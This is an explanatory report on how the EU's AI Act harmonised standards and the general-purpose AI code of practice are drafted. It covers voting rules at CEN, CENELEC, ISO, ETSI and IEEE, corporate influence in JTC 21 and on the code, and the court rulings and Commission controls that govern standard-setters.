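Other AI standards may be published with one fewer vote. Under normal rules, a committee can skip the formal vote if members approved the draft at the enquiry and the committee accepted no technical changes. In October 2025, the two Technical Boards relaxed this rule for the late AI Act standards. If the enquiry vote is positive, JTC 21 can publish the draft straight away and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).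 The boards also asked for a small group of "already-active experts" to finish the six most delayed drafts.

CEN and CENELEC called these measures exceptional and temporary. They pointed out that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. ETUC reported that some of JTC 21's experts were still concerned, and the chair drew up a plan to address their objections. The measures favour people who were already taking part in the drafting. If a comment can't change the text until the next edition, companies will follow the drafters' version in the meantime.

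Consumer groups, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses each have a European organisation with the right to take part but not vote. The first three organisations have been able to submit a formal opinion on a draft since 2017, and the small-business organisation since 2024. CEN received 57 opinions in 2025 across all subjects, 15 of them unfavourable. The committee must consider an unfavourable opinion and reply to it, but may go ahead anyway.

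### Counting the votes

Each national body has one vote on a draft international standard at ISO and the IEC, so China's vote counts the same as Malta's. Some are participating members of the committee, which means they have undertaken to work on the subject and vote on it, but other members may vote too. To pass, a draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 20 for and 10 against, and 10 other members all vote in favour. The draft passes, with exactly two-thirds in favour on the first test and exactly a quarter against on the second. If one of those 10 other members had voted against, the draft would have failed.

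At CEN, at least 55% of the members voting must be in favour, and their countries must contain at least 65% of the population of all the countries that vote. Abstentions don't count. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of weighted votes, with weights from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany. A joint committee's draft goes to whichever organisation leads the project, which for EN 18286 was CEN.

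CEN has 34 members, of which 29 come from the European Economic Area (EEA), meaning the EU countries, Norway and Iceland. The others are Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. When a standard answers a Commission request, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all members and once for the EEA alone. Suppose that everybody votes and only Germany, France and Italy vote against:

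| Count | Members in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 members | 31 (91%) | 417 of 628 million (66%) | Passes |
| The 29 EEA members | 26 (90%) | 245 of 456 million (54%) | Fails |

If the count of all CEN members is positive but the count of EEA members is not, the Technical Board looks for a compromise. If it finds none, the EEA members decide by a weighted vote. If only the EEA count is positive, CEN adopts the standard. Türkiye and the United Kingdom have almost a quarter of the population of CEN's countries, but they can neither force through nor block a standard that supports EU law.

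Germany and France together hold 33% of the EEA population, slightly too little to defeat a draft in the EEA count, but they could do it with Austria. The 14 smallest EEA members could also defeat one there, despite having only about 9% of the population, because fewer than 55% of the members would then be in favour. A company that wants to stop a standard can therefore try to persuade the national committees of a few large countries or of many small ones, and a multinational can try both. A blocking vote can't add text to a standard, however, so it is most useful as a threat during drafting.

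### ETSI and the 2022 change

ETSI, the European body for telecommunications and other digital technology, also writes standards on the security of AI systems. Companies join it directly, alongside governments, universities and research institutes. It usually decides by consensus, but if its members vote, a proposal needs 71% of the weighted votes. A company's weight rises with its financial contribution, which depends on its turnover, so a large manufacturer has many times the votes of a start-up.

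National bodies already voted on ETSI's formal European Standards before 2022, but companies had votes in other decisions, including which work to take on. In its February 2022 standardisation strategy, the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. It also worried about the influence of non-European companies. Harmonised standards have legal effects in the EU, and the Commission did not think control over them should depend on company turnover.

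Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023, therefore reserves the main decisions on standards requested by the Commission to national standards bodies from the EEA. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* lists these decisions as whether to accept a request, whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. CEN and CENELEC introduced their double count to comply with the regulation.

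So far the second count seems to have made little difference at the first of these steps. CEN accepted all 13 requests it received in 2025, including an amendment to the one on AI, and every request put to a vote under the new rules has passed both counts. The more important limit is that the regulation changed only who decides. Companies still send engineers to write ETSI's texts, and they also belong to the national bodies that now hold the vote. The reform therefore reduced the formal power of large and foreign companies in ETSI more than it reduced industry's overall influence.

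### Individual and company ballots at IEEE

The IEEE Standards Association, part of a US-based professional society of engineers, has no national delegations. Some of its projects use individual ballots, in which each person casts one vote on their own behalf. Others use entity ballots, in which each company, agency or university has one vote. In both, at least 75% of the ballot group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. IEEE's Standards Board then checks that the group followed the procedure.

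The choice between individual and entity ballots can greatly affect how much influence a large company has. If a cloud provider enters 12 employees in an individual ballot and a start-up enters its founder, the provider's staff have 12 votes to the start-up's one. IEEE limits this advantage by requiring participants to disclose their employers and by setting rules on balance. An entity ballot gives each company one vote, which is fairer between companies but leaves out independent engineers and concerned citizens. A group of individual participants developed IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard on dealing with ethical concerns during system design.

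| Body | Who votes | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National members | One vote each | Two-thirds of participating members voting; no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | National members | One vote each, plus population | 55% of members and 65% of population |
| CENELEC | National members | One vote each, plus fixed weights | Simple majority of members and 71% of weighted votes |
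| ETSI, standards the EU requests | National bodies from the EEA | Fixed national weights | 71% of weighted votes |
| ETSI, most other documents | Companies and other members | Rises with contribution | Consensus, or 71% of weighted votes |
| IEEE | Individuals or organisations | One vote each | 75% of ballots returned, 75% of those in favour |

### Who holds the posts

The American National Standards Institute, the US member of ISO, provides the secretariat of SC 42. The committee's first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei when he took the post in 2018, so a post that belongs to one country can go to an employee of a foreign company. Not all the posts went to industry. The early convenors of SC 42's working groups included Wo Chang of NIST and David Filip of a university research centre in Dublin.

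Danish Standards, Denmark's national body, runs the secretariat of JTC 21. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's first chair, worked for VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, and later for Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Christian Grafenauer of Germany as a convenor in connection with EN 18286. He is a fellow of StandICT.eu, a project through which the EU helps pay for experts' work on standards.

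The employers of ordinary experts are hard to trace. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's members, the European Commission said the responsible department had no documents showing them.

When a secretariat falls vacant, the Technical Boards choose a national body by simple majority. The guidelines suggest that they consider how much staff and money each candidate would provide, how active it has been, and whether it already leads the matching international committee. These criteria are sensible because a badly run secretariat delays everyone, but they also favour countries with rich national bodies, which can then nominate the chair.

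### Where the money comes from

The international bodies get most of their income from national members' fees and document sales. The ISO figures come from its review of 2024, *Shaping the future through standards*, and the IEC figures come from its performance report.

| Source of income | ISO, 2024 | IEC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | CHF 22.6 million (45%) | CHF 13.2 million (37%) |
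| Sales and royalties | CHF 22.0 million (44%) | CHF 17.2 million (48%) |
| Funds for specific activities | CHF 5.3 million (11%) | – |
| Certification systems | – | CHF 5.2 million (14%) |
| Other | – | CHF 0.5 million (1%) |
| Total | CHF 49.9 million | CHF 36.1 million |

Members of the formal standards bodies pay a fee and get one vote each. Countries that pay ISO more get no extra votes, although losing a large contributor would hurt ISO's finances. ETSI is the exception, since members that contribute more get more votes. Companies can also pay for access at the national level. DIN, for instance, charges most organisations for a committee seat, which lets them see drafts early and help decide Germany's position, but DIN casts the vote.

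Income from sales comes from thousands of customers, none of whom can easily demand a particular clause. But it gives standards bodies an interest in producing documents that companies will buy and in continuing to charge for them. The IEC, which had an operating deficit of CHF 3.4 million in 2025, puts the possibility of standards becoming free at the top of its list of risks. National bodies share this interest because they receive royalties from the IEC, which totalled CHF 11.8 million that year, and also sell standards themselves. DIN, for example, charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286.

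Public money is a smaller source of funding. In 2025 the EU and its partners in the European Free Trade Association committed €2.4 million to running the management centre that CEN and CENELEC share, and CEN lists another €5.8 million in grants for particular projects and translations. Only one of the 16 contracts for these grants concerned a standard that the Commission had requested. Grants can pay for translators, meetings and experts from poorer organisations, but they do not give the Commission a vote. The Commission has more influence over the text through its power to refuse citation.

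The largest contribution to the IEC is experts' time, which hardly appears in its accounts. The IEC has 157 staff and more than 30,000 experts, whom it does not pay. If each expert gave only five days a year, at CHF 1,000 a day, their work would be worth CHF 150 million, about four times the IEC's income. The five days and the daily rate are illustrative, and an active drafter probably gives far more time. Employers pay for most of this work. Some are public laboratories or universities, but a company whose product must meet the standard has an obvious reason to pay.

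When an employer pays for an expert's time, she can take part throughout the months or years in which the group settles the wording, and the committee comes to depend on her. The payment doesn't give the employer a vote, and other experts may reject everything she proposes. In November 2025 the Commission blamed JTC 21's delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. A committee that is short of experts can't easily turn away a qualified engineer over who pays her salary.

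## How much influence do companies have over Europe's AI standards and code?

Company employees are probably the largest group on JTC 21, and a few multinationals are much more active there than most other participants. It is harder to establish how much companies have changed the standards, because drafts and minutes are confidential. For general-purpose models, the EU instead had independent experts write a code of practice under the Commission's AI Office. The office published the drafts, so there is better evidence of company influence on the code, though that influence was not necessarily greater.

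### Two counts of the committee

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one for its January 2025 investigation. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people named as participants in other users' posts, and found a few more through conference profiles. They identified 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
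| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not explained | 29 | 20% |

The campaigners counted both companies and consultancies to reach their headline figure of 55%. They did not explain who the remaining 29 people were. Those people were probably public officials and staff of national standards bodies, but that is a guess. More than half of the company employees worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

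The committee's own survey had a different result. In March 2025 its task group on inclusiveness, chaired by a trade union representative, sent the experts a questionnaire. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people answered or how the task group classed consultants. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had written in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

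Both counts can be accurate, and much of the difference could come from how they classify consultants. A self-employed consultant might well describe herself as independent. If the questionnaire counted all 24 consultants as independent, and 12 of the 29 unexplained people were public officials, then 72 of the campaigners' 143 names, just over half, would belong to the questionnaire's non-industry groups.

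The two counts also covered different people. A LinkedIn search finds people who advertise their work, and consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to do so. A modest bias toward consultants therefore seems likely, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume one. The Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts at the time, so the list probably missed over a quarter of them.

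A questionnaire, however, counts only those who reply, and a survey about inclusiveness may well appeal more to campaigners than to busy engineers. If a committee has 150 company employees and 100 other people, and 60 of the employees and 70 of the others answer, the others make up 54% of the replies but only 40% of the committee.

Even the size of the committee is unclear. CEN-CENELEC puts it at over 300 experts, while the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge cite a figure of over 1,000 in *European standardization in flux* (2026). The larger figure may include people who sit only on national committees.

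The national committees matter because they decide how their countries vote. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. These figures are based on information about actual membership, so they are more reliable than the LinkedIn count, but they cover only three countries. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

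### Who does the work

Most people on a committee's list write very little. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote standards. If those five work for large companies, it makes little difference whether corporate members make up 45% or 55% of the full list.

Interviews with the experts suggest that large companies have an advantage at this stage. For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) attended JTC 21 meetings and interviewed 16 experts. The experts' experiences varied with the kind of organisation they came from, but they agreed that the procedures were hard to understand and that the committee was short of people. Gornet (2025) adds in her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, that experts from large companies tend to work in teams,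 while academics and campaigners struggle to find the time and money. A lone academic has to choose which of JTC 21's five working groups to follow, but a company with a team can follow all of them.

*Generative AI and international standardization* explains that full-time standards experts can more easily advance their employers' agendas because they know how to use the unintuitive procedures. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

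Several people also described companies speaking through more than one delegation. One anonymous expert saw people from seven countries raise their hands and give very similar opinions, and later realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert defend a comment that a colleague had made for another country. Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations.

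These posts give Microsoft's employees some discretion, but they do not give the company three votes, because a head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed. One expert pointed out that a delegate can abstain in a way that leads everyone else to object, support a proposal without enthusiasm, or time a clarifying question well. Microsoft also hosted the February 2024 plenary in its Dublin office. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next meeting.

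A Commission policymaker gave Hennessy and Mügge a more favourable account, saying that people win arguments in standard-setting through knowledge and substance, not political pressure. That may be true, though it would still favour organisations that can pay for the knowledge. It would also allow well-prepared outsiders to win. The few civil society experts on JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights.

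All of this evidence has limits. Hennessy and Mügge relied on ten off-the-record interviews with people they could reach, and many of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources were anonymous. Some experts may have spoken to more than one set of researchers. The accounts agree closely about who has time and money, which participants can easily observe, but they are weaker evidence of what the text would have been without the companies.

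### Did companies change the standards?

In the best-documented dispute, companies reportedly wanted ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, to serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act, but that position lost. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the international standard. A Microsoft employee edited both that standard and the corresponding JTC 21 project.

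Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. After a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year, the experts agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission also concluded that the international standard was unsuitable, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead.

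Part of the disagreement was about the word "risk". ISO uses it to mean the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas in the AI Act it means possible harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If recruitment software wrongly rejects qualified women, a company using ISO's definition could treat this mainly as a danger to its reputation and weigh it against the profit from selling the software. The expert who described the dispute said nobody had challenged ISO's definition in SC 42 until it came up in JTC 21.

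Companies may therefore have more influence on the international texts that the Europeans start from. In its autumn 2024 progress chart, JTC 21 rated more than a third of its planned standards as highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found an editor's name for seven of the international standards, and six of those editors worked for companies.

These facts show who did the editing, but not which requirements another editor would have made stricter. An anonymous expert claims that lobbying is why many ISO/IEC standards contain recommendations instead of requirements. This is plausible because requirements cost companies money, but nobody has published the successive drafts and comments that would test it.

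Gornet offers another explanation for vague standards. She argues that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values. A committee with no company employees might do the same if its members doubted their right to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. The draft on risk management sets no acceptable level of risk, which could be the result of company pressure, caution, or the range of uses the draft has to cover.

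JTC 21's minutes and lists of participants could settle the question of how much influence companies have, and its experts can read them on an internal platform. The Commission has said that CEN and CENELEC cannot share these records with the public because of copyright and data protection, though anyone may apply to join JTC 21 through a national body. The European Ombudsman has since pressed for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

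The Commission can also limit companies' influence, because it comments on drafts and can refuse to cite a standard. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, its opposition appears to have mattered more than the number of company employees taking part.

### Consumers, workers, environmental groups and small firms

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described the roles and grants of the four European organisations that can take part without a vote. The grant figures are annual averages, and the grants cover standards on every subject, not just AI.

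| Organisation | Whom it represents | Role in JTC 21 | EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | Convenes working group 2 | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups | €366,000 |

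SBS holds the most powerful of these posts, convenor of working group 2. The group wrote EN 18286 and is responsible for the standard on risk management, and its convenor judges whether the experts have reached consensus. But SBS represents businesses, some of which sell AI systems. Small firms may want rules that are simple and cheap to follow for the same reasons that large ones do, so their presence is a check on Microsoft more than on industry as a whole.

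ETUC and ANEC have less direct power over the text. Their task group publishes a newsletter, which is the source of much of what outsiders know about the committee, and has proposed ways to make the work more inclusive. ANEC also set up a task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, are among the groups that take part without the same status. Besides StandICT.eu, the EU has funded project grants to recruit experts from civil society, universities and small firms.

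A 2025 Commission evaluation found that EU money mostly offsets the four organisations' costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees found it insufficient. Both can be true because a grant can cover an organisation's existing work and still leave it unable to do more. At an illustrative cost of €80,000 a year per expert, ETUC's grant would pay for between four and five people to cover machinery, chemicals, AI and everything else. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi said that consolidating feedback on the AI standards while attending the meetings was "a full-time job".

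Money is only one of the obstacles. In an interview with the European AI & Society Fund, ANEC's representatives described large differences in technical knowledge. The Commission's evaluation also mentions the length of the process and a lack of skills in standardisation.

The groups' rights apply only at the European level. Hennessy and Mügge cite an official European forum's finding that some ISO and IEC committees had rejected requests from ECOS, ETUC and SBS to take part. These rejections also weaken the groups' position in JTC 21, because many of its drafts have international counterparts. Several interviewees said that experts in JTC 21 sometimes announced they would discuss a file in SC 42, where many of the civil society groups could not take part.

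The Commission says that clearly more experts on consumers, workers and fundamental rights are helping to write Europe's AI standards than take part in standard-setting for other safety laws. Dornier agreed that participation had grown but wanted to see whether it would affect the result. Outsiders still can't tell, because neither these groups' comments on EN 18286 nor the committee's answers are public.

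### A code written by independent experts

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as assessing serious risks and respecting copyright law. Because no harmonised standards existed for these duties, the Act provided for a code of practice. Providers may sign the code or show that they comply in another way.

The European AI Office organised the drafting of the code, and its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open to model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society, copyright holders and academics. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. The office chose independent experts who had expressed interest to chair and vice-chair four working groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The 13 people who eventually wrote the code included Yoshua Bengio, a leading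 AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

Under this arrangement, companies could propose wording for the code, but their employees could not edit the text, which removed one of the advantages companies have in JTC 21. Participants could also comment on each draft in writing, and the chairs received 354 submissions on the first one.

However, the AI Office gave model providers an advantage by inviting them to separate workshops with the chairs during each round of drafting. The Commission justified this by saying that the code was mainly addressed to them. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, found that 15 of the invited organisations, nearly half, were American companies. About 350 other organisations could not attend.

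Those organisations had only large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. They could apply for speaking slots, but sometimes the deadline passed before they had seen the document. In the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the organisers promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but the campaigners' sources said this had not happened. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

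In a January 2025 meeting with the Commission, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but they didn't each get more time with the chairs. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not require the office to include civil society.

Critics also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office, a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and CEPS's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners had prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman.

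The consultants prepared meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have hidden an inconvenient argument, but the campaigners found no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

### What changed between the drafts

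Confidential lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments make it possible to compare the companies' requests with changes in the code's drafts, which cannot be done for JTC 21. Both companies asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the code's list of systemic risks, which signatories had to assess, to a weaker list of risks for possible consideration. The second draft, of December 2024, had discrimination on the mandatory list. The third, of March 2025, moved it to the optional one.

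The copyright rules became weaker at the same time. The second draft would have required companies to run copyright checks on datasets obtained from others. The third required "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets. A ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright also became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Google and Microsoft had argued that the earlier measures reversed the burden of proof in copyright law.

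The companies' requests and the chairs' changes are documented, but the causal link between them is an inference, though a reasonable one. The chairs may have accepted the companies' legal argument that the draft went further than the AI Act. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have defended either draft. They could have made the changes without yielding to pressure, but they may also have worried that companies would refuse to sign.

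That worry had some basis. A voluntary code is of little use if the main developers reject it, and Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue that the Commission invited companies to bargain with their signatures by making signatures the measure of success. Nemitz is a former director at the Commission. They also allege that, towards the end, the Commission met bilaterally with a few leading American companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest text.

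The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. It requires signatories with the most advanced models to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but the code did not restore large-scale discrimination to the list of named risks. Google signed the code, but Meta did not.

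### Did public management reduce company influence?

The code's drafting process reduced companies' control. Academics and other independent experts wrote the code, outsiders could read the drafts for free, and researchers could later trace particular changes to particular demands. None of this is possible for EN 18286. The larger amount of evidence about companies' influence over the code therefore doesn't show that they had more influence over it than over the standards.

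The drafting of the code was publicly managed, but access was less equal than in JTC 21, where ANEC's expert can at least sit in the same working group as Microsoft's. Model providers had meetings about the code without consumer groups present. They could also threaten not to sign it, a threat that works poorly against a harmonised standard. A company that ignores the standard loses the presumption of conformity, but one that refuses to sign the code also embarrasses the Commission.

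The Commission organised the drafting of the code but had limited control over the final text. When a member of the European Parliament complained that the code allowed exemptions from the Act's rules on recording energy use, the Commission replied that it could only assess the code as a whole, not amend particular provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). It therefore had to accept or reject a text that had taken ten months to write, shortly before the Act's obligations were due to apply.

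### The twin-track proposal

Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw propose splitting the work between the standards bodies and the Commission. Under their plan, which the University of Birmingham published in 2025, the Commission would preside over the drafting of "common specifications" to replace the contested standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had also suggested common specifications for questions of safety and fundamental rights that the standards leave open.

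The proposal has one clear advantage over the code of practice: common specifications need no signatures. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, a company that follows them is presumed to conform, and one that doesn't must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. A company could still lobby against a strict limit on error rates in recruitment software, but it couldn't undermine the limit by refusing to sign.

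However, the test for moving a standard to the Commission is very broad. Almost every system that the AI Act classes as high-risk affects people whose interests can conflict with the provider's, so the Commission might have to take over most of the ten areas in its original request, including technical ones such as accuracy and cybersecurity. To write the documents, it would need many more officials than the dozen or so who reviewed the drafts in 2025, or would have to rely more on outside experts, some of whom would again come from companies.

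It would probably also require a change in the law. The Act lets the Commission write common specifications as a fallback, for instance when standards are late or do not protect fundamental rights well enough. Yeung argued that the missed deadline of August 2025 allowed the Commission to use this power. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

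Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) objects in *Common Specifications* that the alternative, common specifications, lacks established safeguards. It describes the drafting procedures as unclear and warns that common specifications could undermine the European standards system. Hennessy and Mügge likewise think that heavy intervention by the Commission could damage that system's legitimacy. CEN and CENELEC have many faults, but they hold a public enquiry and a vote by countries. Yeung and Shaw call for a more open process but leave its mechanisms for further work, so their proposal is hard to compare with the existing one.

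The code's history suggests that those mechanisms should require the Commission, if it led the drafting, to publish minutes of any separate meetings with companies, give other groups comparable time with the drafters before the main choices were settled, and explain in writing why it had weakened a requirement. CEN and CENELEC could adopt most of these measures for JTC 21 without a change in the AI Act, although publishing the working papers would mean changing their own confidentiality rules.

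## Can courts and public authorities hold private standard-setters to account?

Courts and public authorities have most control over a private standards body when a public authority decides whether to give a finished standard legal force, and much less while the body is drafting it. In the EU, their control rests on two court rulings and on the European Commission's powers under the AI Act and Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's main law on standardisation.

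### James Elliott and the status of standards

A dispute over a damaged building in Dublin required the EU's Court of Justice to decide whether a harmonised standard counts as law. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre there with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and water, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder paid for the repairs and sued the supplier. Their contract called for stone that met an Irish standard, which reproduced a harmonised standard from CEN.

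Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret the standard, since the Court interprets EU law and CEN is a private association. In October 2016 the Court answered that it did, because the standard was part of EU law. It reasoned that the standard had legal effects, since a product that met it benefited from the presumption of conformity, and that these effects began only when the Commission published the reference to the standard. CEN had also written the standard to implement an EU directive, at the Commission's request and under its supervision.

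This reasoning depends on public control. If the Commission approved whatever CEN sent, it would be hard to explain why a private association's document should count as law. The European Ombudsman later relied on the ruling to remind the Commission that it must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

In the builder's case, the Court also held that the European standard did not bind the Irish judges in a dispute over a private contract, and that the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the stone was fit for its purpose under Irish sales law. By the same logic, a company that follows an AI standard is presumed to comply with parts of the AI Act, but not with every other law.

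Equality law is the most relevant example. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes a February 2025 decision by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way. France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both acted before any AI Act standard existed. A recruiter whose software met a lenient standard on bias could therefore still lose a discrimination case.

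*James Elliott* left open whether the Court of Justice could strike down a standard as well as interpret one. A rejected job applicant would struggle to challenge a standard for recruitment software directly, because people who challenge an EU act must usually show that it affects them individually, and such a standard affects millions. The applicant would have a better chance by suing in a national court and persuading the judge to ask the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision to cite the standard was valid.

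The Court also didn't settle how much discretion a standards body may have. In *Meroni* (1958), it had ruled that a European authority could not hand broad discretionary powers to private bodies. The AI standards would test that rule more severely than the Dublin case did, because deciding how much unfairness is tolerable involves far more discretion than deciding how to measure the strength of crushed stone.

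### Public.Resource.Org and access to standards

If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it without paying. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org, which puts laws and standards online, and Right to Know, made this claim in 2018 when they asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel from coated objects. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned it in March 2024.

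EU law on access to documents allows the Commission to withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court held that the public interest in disclosing the standards outweighed the sellers' commercial interests. It reasoned that the standards were part of EU law under *James Elliott*, and that the rule of law requires free access to the law. People need to be able to find out their rights and duties, and whether a product meets the rules.

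The judges did not rule on whether copyright protects harmonised standards, because the public interest was enough to decide the case. Standards bodies can therefore keep selling them, and someone who obtains a copy from the Commission has no clear right to republish it.

The ruling is of limited use for public participation because it covers a standard only once the standard is part of EU law. People who wanted to influence EN 18286, for example, needed the text during the public enquiry, months before the Commission cited it, and the ruling gave them no right to a copy then.

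### The Commission's controls

The European Commission has powers before, during and after the drafting of a harmonised standard. It starts by sending a request that sets out the subjects, a deadline and reporting duties. It sent the first AI request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The Commission based that request on the proposal for the Act, as it noted in the 2025 request that replaced it. JTC 21 therefore began work while the Parliament and national governments were still changing the law it was supposed to support.

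The 2025 request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on their progress and on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part effectively. In principle, a request is a good place to set conditions on how the drafting works, because the standards bodies have to decide whether to accept it. But the Commission has not required them to publish who employs the experts.

During the drafting, the Commission relies on seven observers in JTC 21, five of whom work in the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out, according to its reply to the Ombudsman. The observers attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems that could later prevent citation. The Commission says standards often failed at the final stage when it relied on outside consultants to check them.

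The Commission then assesses the finished standard. For AI, it has decided to use its own staff, from the AI Office and its Joint Research Centre, instead of outside consultants. The staff use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting the law, leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and contain tests that others can reproduce. Its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

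Some of JTC 21's work fits this checklist badly. The draft risk management standard lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which seems to leave them considerable choice. EN 18286 mainly covers a company's procedures, but Article 17 of the Act requires those procedures, and the Commission cited the standard. Officials evidently have to use judgement in applying the checklist.

In February 2025, a trial assessment of all the drafts found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their scope. The findings were useful to the committee because it could still change the texts. They also show that the Commission's monitoring has been more than a formality.

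The Commission separately found that ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy Article 17. This is probably the best example so far of the Commission rejecting an approach that large companies reportedly favoured. A company may still want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its customers, but it gives the company no presumption of conformity.

The Commission reviews whether a standard follows the proper procedure and meets legal requirements. If it does, the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content. The review is therefore strong where the law is precise, but where the law asks only for an "acceptable" level of risk, officials would find it hard to reject a lenient method as unlawful.

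Citation gives the standard its legal effect. The Commission used to publish references in the part of the Official Journal for notices, but after *James Elliott* it moved them to the part for legislation. In its reply to the Ombudsman it listed other improvements it had made since the ruling, including a new template for requests and guidance for officials on checking standards. (It also listed its handbook on standardisation, although the edition it cites dates from 2015, the year before the ruling.)

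The Commission may find it harder to decide on the bias standard, prEN 18283, than on EN 18286. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano expects it to help determine how providers test their systems for bias and what counts as fair under Article 10 of the Act. She argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power over both.

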